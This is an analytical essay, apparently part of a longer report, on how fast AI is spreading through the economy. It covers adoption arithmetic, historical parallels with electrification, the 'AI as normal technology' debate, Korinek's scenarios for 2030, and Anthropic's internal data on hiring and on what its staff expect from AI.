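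AI in 2026 resembles the internet of 2000 in several ways. Basic use is common almost everywhere, intensive use is concentrated in places with many technical workers, and most firms have changed little about how they operate. If the gains again depend on having skilled staff nearby, they will go mostly to prosperous cities.

The parallel is weaker in two respects. In 2000, advanced use of the internet usually required programmers and expensive equipment, which a firm in a small town would have struggled to find. The same firm can now subscribe to an AI agent for perhaps $100 a month and have it do some of the programming, so poorer counties could catch up sooner. The internet study also ended at the height of the dot-com boom, when technology companies were paying unusually high salaries, so some of the wage growth may not have lasted.

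A more basic difference is that the early signs in exposed cities are of fewer entry-level jobs, not higher wages for people who use the technology. Average pay could still rise there. For example, an office with ten juniors on $60,000 and ten seniors on $140,000 has an average salary of $100,000. If five juniors leave and the office doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $113,000, though nobody has had a raise. A study of county wages like the one on the internet could record this as a 13% gain from AI, with such gains concentrated in the cities with the most office work.

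## What slows the step from a capable model to a changed economy?

AI explains only a small part of the recent growth in American output per hour, even though current models can do a great deal of office work. Its contribution can be small because it is roughly the product of four fractions: the share of workers who use AI, the share of their hours they use it for, the share of that time it saves, and the share of the saved time they turn into extra output.

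Suppose a third of workers use AI for a fifth of their hours, finish that work in 30% less time, and spend half of the time saved on more work. Output rises by 0.33 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 1%. In an imaginary AI company where 90% of the staff use AI for 60% of their hours, finish that work in half the time, and spend 80% of the time saved on more work, output rises by 22%. The middle rows of the table change one number at a time.

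| | Workers using AI | Share of their hours | Time saved | Saved time turned into output | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary economy | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| More users | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.7% |
| More hours per user | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| More time saved | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7% |
| More saved time put to use | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| AI company | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 22% |

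No single change raises the ordinary economy's gain above 3%. Better models mainly increase the time saved, and even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the first row's gain would be only 3.3%. The 22% figure is a little cautious because it assumes that staff work at their old pace in the hours they save. If they use AI in those hours too, the figure is closer to 30%.

Even the 1% gain may be too high, because the first row assumes that AI is used in 6.6% of work hours. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40% of adults used generative AI in 2024, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. At 3.5%, the gain falls to about half a percent. Each cause of delay keeps at least one of the four numbers low.

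### Learning and reorganisation

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the classic account of a technology that was slow to change the economy. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was running. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, and the building had to be strong enough to support all the equipment. The first factories to go electric mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts, so they saved some fuel but gained little else.

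The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But that usually meant building a new factory, and owners were slow to scrap one that still worked. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. David credited the spread of motors with roughly half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

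The lenders in Mary Daly's example, who use AI only to review loan documents, are like the factories that kept their old shafts. Users have to learn too. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use of these models jumped when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so some of the learning that looks necessary may only make up for poor design.

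*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though they adopted newer ones faster. That is close to the 50 or so years over which technology jobs have spread between American cities, but the two figures measure different things. Comin and Hobijn dated a country's first use of a technology, not the point when use became common. By that measure chatbots have almost no lag, since people in most countries could open one within months. The 45-year average is therefore a poor guide to AI, because the slow part comes after a country starts using it.

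Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a general-purpose technology first makes productivity look worse than it is, then better. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them onto redesigning its processes, so output and measured productivity fall by 10%. The improved process is an asset, but national accounts mostly leave out assets of that kind. A few years later, all 100 workers are back in production and make 115 units. The statistics record a 28% rise from the low point, although the real improvement is 15%. When the economists added the missing investment that went with computers and software, they found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level.

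The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, thinks the economy may now be on the falling part of the productivity J-curve. This is plausible but hard to test while it is happening, because wasteful spending on AI would cause the same dip. Measured productivity has been growing well, so any dip must be small enough for other improvements to hide it.

### Connecting AI to a firm's data and software

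Even a model with expert knowledge of agronomy has no information about what a particular farmer planted, what she sprayed last year or what her equipment can do. Someone has to connect it to those records and decide what it may read and change. OpenAI sends engineers to customers to do this work. They have worked with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, to set up tailored recommendations for applying pesticides.

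A project like that requires knowledge of both the problem and the AI tools, as well as access to the company's systems. One person in a start-up may have all three, but in a large company they tend to be spread across departments with separate budgets, and getting permissions alone can take months. Until the project is finished, staff can use AI only for what they can paste into a chat window, which keeps the share of working hours in which they use AI low, even among willing users.

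### Errors and the cost of checking

Suppose a report takes an analyst an hour to write. An agent drafts it after five minutes of instructions, she checks the draft for 15 minutes, and if it's wrong she writes the report herself. When one draft in ten is wrong, a report takes her 26 minutes on average. When half are wrong, it takes her 50 minutes, and she may reasonably not bother using the agent. But even with a flawless agent, she would spend 20 minutes on each report as long as she had to check it. After a certain point, greater accuracy saves her less time than having good enough reason to skip the check.

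Long jobs make this harder because small errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, unless it catches and repairs its own errors. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call the difference between doing a task once and doing it dependably the "capability-reliability gap", and compare it to a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. A paper they co-wrote proposes that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (reported by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

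The best data on checking AI's work comes from programming. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) cite SWE-chat, a dataset on how open-source developers work with coding agents. Only 44% of the agents' code survived into what the developers saved. Changes that developers accepted without proper review introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of changes written by people alone. The developers volunteered to have their work logged, so they may not be typical. Simon Willison, the programmer who redrew the Census chart, says that supervising agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 a.m.

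The quality of coding agents' work varies a good deal. Developers submit changes to a shared project as "pull requests", which someone else reviews and accepts or rejects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) collects earlier findings on these requests, which show that agents do best on simple, low-risk changes such as documentation, and that projects using them tend to end up with more complex code, which is harder to maintain. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 accepted requests for 90 days and found that, on several measures of quality and upkeep, agents differed more from one another than from people. A firm that picks the right agent may therefore have little more to check than with human code, but it has to find out which agent that is.

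### Rules, liability and trust

A doctor is legally responsible for a diagnosis she signs, whatever helped her reach it. Most American doctors now use AI, according to an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, but that includes software that types up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation give doctors reasons to keep AI away from the decision itself, and better models don't weaken those reasons much.

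Public institutions can be slower still. American air traffic control runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the people involved know the delay is harmful. A better AI model would not remove the obstacles to replacing that technology.

Rules and competition can also absorb the time that AI saves. If a lawyer drafts motions twice as fast, she may file twice as many, and so may her opponent. The court would then have more motions to read, while outcomes for clients would stay about the same. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happens in scientific research as well as in law. Some of the extra work would count towards GDP, since clients pay for it.

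Doubt about what AI can do also slows its adoption. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 for *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute. Just over half said AI could already write routine business emails and documents as well as a skilled professional, and 19% said it never would. Asked about a task well suited to AI, about 30% expected it to save no time, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half. People who expect no benefit from a tool seldom try it, so they don't find out if they were wrong.

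Employers can order staff to use AI, but that doesn't make it useful. In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs and credited AI with making smaller teams possible. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist there, wrote that the company had "shoved AI down everyone's throats" and that she saw "very limited gains in productivity". She turned down a 75% raise and left.

### Physical work and the slowest step

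Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive companion to the Korinek paper, uses a nurse as its example. AI can chart her patients' vital signs, order supplies and help draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient. Even if the paperwork disappeared, she wouldn't gain a whole free shift, because bathing patients, taking blood samples and doing rounds would take as long as before.

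Korinek and colleagues classify 62% of American workers as having "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. From records of Claude use, they estimate that AI already has a significant role in about 22% of the work in those jobs and about 1% of the work in all others. Their model leaves out advances in robotics, so a breakthrough there would change the 1% figure.

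Jobs with no physical work also have slow steps. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who took up an AI tool with similar ones who hadn't, and compared how their activity changed. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete tasks alone. Together the three raised the number of saved changes to code by 180%, while the number of projects rose by 50% and finished releases by 30%.

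MIT Sloan divides software production into six stages, from writing lines of code to releasing a product, and people slow the later ones. The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily one input can replace another, and economists estimate it at 0.25 between AI and human effort. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and 0.25 allows little more flexibility. In the standard formula, with equal weight on each input, doubling the AI input raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited supply of AI raises it by only 26% unless people also contribute more.

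How much AI speeds up a developer's work depends on how much of her time she spends writing code. Studies cited by Narayanan and Kapoor found that this share ranges from 9% to 61%. If AI made coding instant, a developer at the low end would get through 10% more work and one at the high end about 156% more. Even when developers produce more software, it may change little. Across four app stores, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use, presumably because people had no more hours to spend on their phones.

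### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor turned observations like these into a general argument in their 2025 essay. They divide the path from invention to effect into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products from it, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model speeds up only the first. They expect the economic effects to be "slow (on the timescale of decades)", as quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay.

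They don't predict that models will stop improving. When some readers came round to their view after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, they said those readers had misunderstood it, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against it either. Testing their argument therefore requires evidence about AI's use and results rather than benchmark scores.

Critics reply that AI skips several of the steps that slowed electricity. A factory owner had to buy motors and wiring, while anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that "deployment is not diffusion" and that what matters is how many people use a tool, for how long and for what. They concede that removing the wait for equipment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and then took another year to reach 200 million. But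 by July 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, and this renewed growth doesn't fit well with the pattern they describe, a burst of curiosity followed by a slow climb. The evidence on time spent supports them better, since average weekly hours of AI use at work have stayed flat.

AI can also reach firms through software they already own. Microsoft has built its assistant, Copilot, into Windows and Office, which office workers in much of the world use every day. Vivek (2026) reported in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers were paying for Copilot by July 2026, and that far fewer used it weekly. Some firms may prefer a rival or free product, so these figures don't measure AI use as a whole, but they do show that adding an assistant to familiar software isn't enough to sell it.

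I think the strongest reply is that AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it, whereas electric motors could not redesign the factory. A coding agent can write the link between a model and a firm's old database, and rewrite it when the database changes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes customers who use agents to make software they would once have bought. The paper finds growth in public activity on GitHub in 99% of 184 economies, and 13.7 million new developer accounts in one quarter, compared with an average of 5.9 million in 2023 and 2024. It warns that these counts don't show how much usable software resulted or whether agents caused the rise.

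New firms could also speed up the change. They have no old process to dismantle, and if they are much more productive, they can take customers from slower rivals, so the economy can change even if those rivals never reorganise. Electric motors similarly spread early in growing industries that were building new plants anyway.

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the forecast *AI 2027*, gives more weight to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a smarter system still faces the same courts, customers and hospitals, though they grant in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, argues that the essay has significant flaws and remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. It says that AI may be very different from a normal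 technology, and that better governance is therefore urgent.

The argument also applies only to those who have to change an organisation before they can use AI. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asks whether AI is normal at all. By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, he agrees with them that effects on jobs will be slow but disagrees about danger. They accept part of his point, since attackers don't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. A bank may need two years to approve an AI system that a fraudster can use right away, so some harms can arrive well before the benefits.

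### What firms found when they deployed agents

Software is the fairest test of the two sides because it suits rapid change better than almost any other work. It involves no physical labour and few legal restrictions, developers adopted agents early, and computers can run many of the checks. If AI can overcome the old barriers quickly in any field, it should do so in software.

Agents have taken over much of the work of writing code. Google reported in May 2026 that a team of them had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan found that the prompt had grown to many thousands of lines, and that Google did not say how many attempts it took to write the prompt. They still count the project as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help, though the human effort had moved to deciding what to ask for.

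Narayanan and Kapoor call this the "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI shrinks the middle layer, writing code, while people still decide what to build and answer for what they deliver. They argue that better models won't shrink the outer layers much. Once AI can make a particular decision, every competitor can use it to do the same, so the valuable human choices move to harder questions. Accountability stays with people partly because societies choose to keep it there.

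Demirer's evidence partly contradicts their view, and he may disagree with them himself. He told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people finish because AI isn't good at them. Better agents could remove these bottlenecks. His data don't show how much of the delay these bottlenecks cause, and the study predates the strongest agents of late 2026.

Companies have often announced job cuts because of AI before using it to do the work. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts to staff in anticipation of AI, and 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, asks companies that plan AI layoffs whether they have a tested system ready to do the work. Nine times out of ten, he says, they don't. New York asks employers to declare on mass-layoff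 notices whether AI is a cause, and by late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had ticked the box. Its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers facing layoffs. Employers fill in the form themselves and may prefer not to say, so the true number of AI layoffs is probably higher.

Employment of software engineers is still growing, but Federal Reserve economists estimate that since ChatGPT's release it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor report.

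The evidence from software favours Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the mechanism, because the gains shrink at each step, and they do so where people have to decide, check or take responsibility. The evidence doesn't favour their timeline of decades, since a 30% rise in releases within a few years is a large change compared with electricity, which took about four decades to do much for factories. Their timeline looks more convincing for hospitals, courts and building sites than for work done entirely on a screen.

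### How adoption shapes the forecasts for 2030

Disagreement over how fast AI will spread is one reason predictions about jobs diverge so sharply, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). In a diagram of the debate, its researchers place Narayanan and Kapoor with those who expect AI to take more than ten years to do many work tasks reliably, and Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, with those who expect it to take five to ten.

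Korinek says in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however amazing its abilities. His paper with Jones and others builds this into a model of the American economy. It describes three possible versions of 2030 but does not estimate how likely each one is.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
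| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Rise in productivity on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker's effort | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows determine how much more the economy gets from the same workers and equipment. The gain is close to labour's share of income (0.6), times the share of tasks within AI's reach, times the share of that work done with AI, times the productivity gain expressed as a logarithm. In the substantial scenario that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3.2%. GDP rises by more, because companies also invest in more equipment when it becomes more useful.

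The next table shows how much AI's ability and its adoption each contribute. Within each row, the paper's assumptions about what AI can do stay the same, and only the share of work that people do with it changes. The paper's own scenarios are on the diagonal.

| Productivity gain by 2030 | 20% adoption | 40% adoption | 60% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest abilities | 0.7% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Substantial abilities | 1.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
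| Extreme abilities | 4.8% | 9.6% | 14.4% |

Higher adoption alone triples the gain in every row. The assumptions about what AI can do multiply it by almost seven, so they account for more of the twentyfold difference between the modest and extreme scenarios. But slow adoption can prevent most of the gain from more capable AI. With extreme abilities and 20% adoption, roughly the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the gain is a third of that in the extreme scenario.

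All three scenarios start from the same estimate, that in mid-2026 people used AI for 10% of the work it could affect. Use is assumed to reach half of that work by mid-2029 in the extreme scenario, in late 2030 in the substantial one, and in about 2036 in the modest one. Even the modest pace is faster than the spread of electric motors. If AI use grew along the same kind of curve as the motors' share of factory power, it would go from 10% to about 16% by the start of 2030. Extreme AI abilities would then add 3.8%. The comparison is rough because horsepower and office tasks are different things, but it suggests that even the modest scenario assumes fairly quick adoption.

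The public is as divided as the experts. The median American in the survey expected workers to use AI for 40% of the tasks it could do by 2030. A quarter of respondents said 22% or less and another quarter said 61% or more, so the middle half of the answers spans all three scenarios. Some of the economists who reviewed the paper thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible.

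Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reported that Korinek expects the next year or two to show how fast AI is spreading, although other shocks to the economy could hide the early signs. The three paths hardly differ before the end of 2027, and no survey collects the number needed to tell them apart. Korinek and colleagues inferred the starting 10% from the Census Bureau's counts of firms that use AI, lowering the estimate because those firms use it for few tasks and only some of the time.

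## Are people in the hubs seeing everyone's future early?

National statistics can't yet show which of the three scenarios for 2030 the economy is following, but AI companies are much further along. Anthropic reorganised its work around AI agents in 2026 and has published a good deal about the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the company "could be a leading indicator" of how AI will change work and hiring elsewhere.

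### What changed inside Anthropic

By June 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By September it was writing more than 90%, according to a securities filing cited in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

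In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so this estimate is less reliable than a count of code.

Employees now spend much of their day directing agents. By August, agents ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked, and for 19 hours in the research division, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. For someone working 40 hours a week, six to one is 240 agent hours, or roughly one and a half agents running day and night. An agent hour isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's work, and the count excludes agents that run entirely on their own.

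People can't keep up with what the agents produce, and even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read all of it. Employees spend 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%, and an agent spends about 80% of a typical session waiting for someone to respond. IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026) reported that meetings take up 20% more time per person than a year earlier. One engineer compared the job to looking after children who all want attention at once. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business.

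Junior staff also fell from 27% of Anthropic's new technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. In April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, according to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

These are shares, though, and the company tripled in size over the past year. If technical hiring also tripled, 9% of it provides as many junior jobs as 27% did before. Among existing staff, technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the company, and juniors fell from 21% to 14% of technical staff. With those shares, a company that grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people would have gone from about 128 junior technical staff to about 235. The periods don't match exactly, but Anthropic almost certainly employs more junior technical staff than it did. A company that wasn't growing would have had to reduce its junior staff to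 reach the same shares.

### Faster work and faster progress

Writing 45 times as much code hasn't made Anthropic's research even twice as fast. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company judged that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If coding once took 45% of a researcher's time and now takes none, the research goes about 1.8 times as fast, however much code the agents write. Some of the extra code is presumably also work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

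In October 2026, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

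The two companies disagree less than they seem to, because Anthropic mostly counted the work that goes into research while Google DeepMind measured how fast the resulting models improve. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could work much faster without changing the index much. Google may also have had weaker tools. In *Google doesn’t need the LLM crown*, Albergotti (2026) judged in August that Google's best models were six months behind the leaders at coding.

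Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more optimistic in an interview published in late November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October index is firmer evidence than a remark in an interview, though newer models could have made it out of date.

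### What insiders and the public expect

In August 2026 Anthropic's economists asked 1,334 of the company's staff mostly the same questions as Korinek and colleagues' survey of 10,980 American adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can already do but disagreed about almost everything that comes next. The table adds two figures from PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary of the full study.

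| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect that AI could make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (for US adults, only those who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could cover by 2030 (workers only) | 28% | 75% |
| Think AI could do four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 (workers only) | 5% | Over half |
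| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The economists calculated the last row by putting each person's answers into the model behind Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. Even the public's answers imply growth at about twice the usual American rate, which few of the public would probably have predicted if asked directly.

The two groups' answers about time savings explain more of the growth gap than anything else, and they partly describe the present. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". But most of Anthropic's staff say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, so daily use isn't underwhelming for them. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails has less reason to expect that AI will soon do most of her job.

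The public survey drew on an online panel that people choose to join. The economists also dropped "don't know" answers, which made up 12% to 21% of responses, depending on the question. If 15% of adults were unsure about a Nobel-level discovery, the 39% would fall to about 33% of everyone asked. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The 1,334 staff who answered are about a quarter of Anthropic's workforce, and those most excited about AI may have been the most likely to respond. But even if everyone else at the company thought like the general public, about 52% of all staff would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The public's expectations are also moving closer to the staff's. When the polling firm asked a new sample of 7,613 adults the same question in September, 44% expected such a discovery.

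Experts and forecasters outside Anthropic gave much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good prediction records, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming AI reaches that level this century. This milestone is harder to reach than the one Anthropic's staff considered, because slow progress in a single occupation would delay it. The panel's forecasts are therefore compatible with an engineer handing 80% of her work to AI in 2030.

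AI experts are also more positive about jobs than the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the share who are positive about AI's effect on jobs at 73% of experts and 23% of Americans. Expertise alone doesn't explain who is positive, though. Among both American workers and Anthropic's staff, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong in both groups. The staff expect AI to do more, but they don't seem to have a different theory of how the labour market works.

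### The Bay Area and the rest of California

The split also appears among people who live near the AI companies, most of whom don't work for them. The Carnegie Endowment's California programme surveyed the state's residents in the summer of 2025. *The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025) reports that more than half of employed people in the Bay Area said AI had changed their career path, shifted their career focus or made them consider how it might affect their prospects. Elsewhere in California, majorities said it had made no difference to their careers or plans. The Bay Area figure includes both people who changed careers and people who only considered how AI might affect them.

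Bay Area workers were also more likely to use AI every day and to say it had made them more productive. On most questions about work, people in Los Angeles answered more like residents of the Central Valley, a largely agricultural region, than like people in the Bay Area. This is evidence against the idea that the main divide is between big cities and everywhere else. Klaus and Baldassare don't compare people in the same occupation, so the Bay Area's lead may come from its unusually large number of software jobs rather than from its proximity to AI developers.

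Bay Area residents were less likely than other Californians to think AI would reduce the number of jobs, even though they had seen more of its effects. The Decoder reports the same pattern in a national Anthropic survey, in which 54% of people who use AI daily at work worried about losing jobs to it, compared with 70% of those who don't use it at all. Daily users may have learned where AI falls short. They are also more likely to have jobs that AI helps with, and in the Bay Area the industry was bringing in money as well as new tools. People there were still more worried than other Californians about bias, made-up answers and worse work.

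### The case for an early sample

AI companies sell their models to anyone who pays, so an insurer in Des Moines can subscribe to models much like those Anthropic's engineers use. On this view, software changed before other work for reasons unrelated to California. Models had plenty of code to learn from, a computer can run a program to see if it works, and programmers were building tools for themselves. Shumer's warning in February that lawyers and accountants were next rests on the same reasoning.

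Some evidence from Anthropic supports the idea that people in the hubs are seeing everyone's future early. Its sales staff closed more deals each, and the company processed more contracts. An administrative assistant there built an agent that manages calendars and sorts email, and said the team no longer used Claude just to help with entry-level office work. Outside the company, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, found that people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If that holds generally, a veteran accountant in Nebraska could get more out of an agent than a newcomer to accounting in San Francisco.

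The models are also improving quickly. The length of tasks that AI can reliably complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to measurements by the research organisation METR cited by The Next Web. At that pace, if a model can complete a one-hour task today, then in three years models could complete tasks of about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but even a shorter run would bring a lot of office work within reach.

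It is only partly true that everyone can buy the same AI, because AI companies' own staff use models before release and run them for longer. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (2026), by the technology writer Michael Parekh, compares a 36-hour research run, which uses 31 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), with a $200-a-month plan, which provides about 3 million tokens in the same time if used to its limit. At the highest list prices, the run would cost about $1,250, and a firm that ran such jobs back to back all year would pay about $300,000.

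If prices fall, that advantage will be temporary. But companies may also decide not to release some models. Parekh cites Axios reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be safely released, and that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. If the companies do that, the hubs would have AI that other places might never get, and would be a poor guide to those places' future.

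### Reasons to doubt the comparison

A programmer can often find out within minutes whether an agent's code runs. A lawyer may wait years to find out whether a contract holds up in court, and a teacher can't run a lesson a thousand times overnight to compare versions. Much of Anthropic's own business is also computer work for which it controls the code, data and permissions, so it avoids many of the delays that hospitals and banks face.

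Anthropic's results outside software are hard to interpret because demand for Claude was soaring in the same months that employees were adopting new AI tools. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted the tools, which rules out the explanation that adopters were simply better workers all along. But a salesperson would have closed more deals as demand grew, even if her AI agent hadn't helped.

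The evidence on engineers is better because it includes a comparison group. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and the adopters added much more code afterwards. The engineers' colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. But the engineers chose when to start, as the economists acknowledge. Someone who takes up agents at the start of a large new project would have written more code that month anyway. Anthropic concedes that more code doesn't necessarily mean better software or more revenue.

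Anthropic's staff are also unusual because they applied to work at an AI company, which hired them partly for their skill with the technology. Records of ordinary Claude users can help show how much of the staff's advantage comes from practice, which anyone can get, and how much from who they are. As described earlier, people who had signed up at least six months before had somewhat more successful conversations. Part of the 5-point gap came from their choice of tasks, but 3 or 4 points remained when Anthropic compared similar conversations.

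The remaining gap could reflect learning, but it could also appear if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of new users succeed 75% of the time and the other half succeed 55% of the time, for an average of 65%. If half of the weaker group gives up within six months, the average among those who remain is about 68%. Experienced users would then appear about 3 points better than new users, even though none of them had improved.

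Experienced users are also 7 percentage points more likely to use Claude for work, and the schooling needed to understand their prompts rises by almost a year for each year since they joined. Both differences could arise because people become more ambitious with experience, or because programmers and researchers signed up first. Experienced users go back and forth with Claude more and hand over whole tasks less, which is the opposite of what happened at Anthropic. Some of the people who delegate most had probably moved from the chat service to Claude Code, which these figures don't cover.

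Even if the whole gap came from learning, practice with a chatbot couldn't explain much of the difference between Anthropic and an ordinary office, where people have different tasks, different tools and different permissions to use them.

Many of the people who describe this future also have a financial stake in it. Anthropic published its employment and expectations studies on 16 October 2026, about a month before its IPO. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that the Yale sociologist Julián Posada told the Guardian that the employment report came from "a company that wants to sell shares" and noted that no outside auditors had checked it. Most of the data are internal, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. The 90% figure for code is more trustworthy than the estimate that Claude led 26% of the research, because it comes from a securities filing,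 where companies are legally liable for false statements.

Insiders can also sincerely expect changes too early. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and concluded that AI was "radically changing the nature of work" for software developers. The company later estimated that, six months after the survey, Claude still led less than 1% of its research and development. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. The share at Anthropic was still 80% in June 2026, so he was right about the direction there but too early, and the rest of the software industry hasn't reached 90% either.

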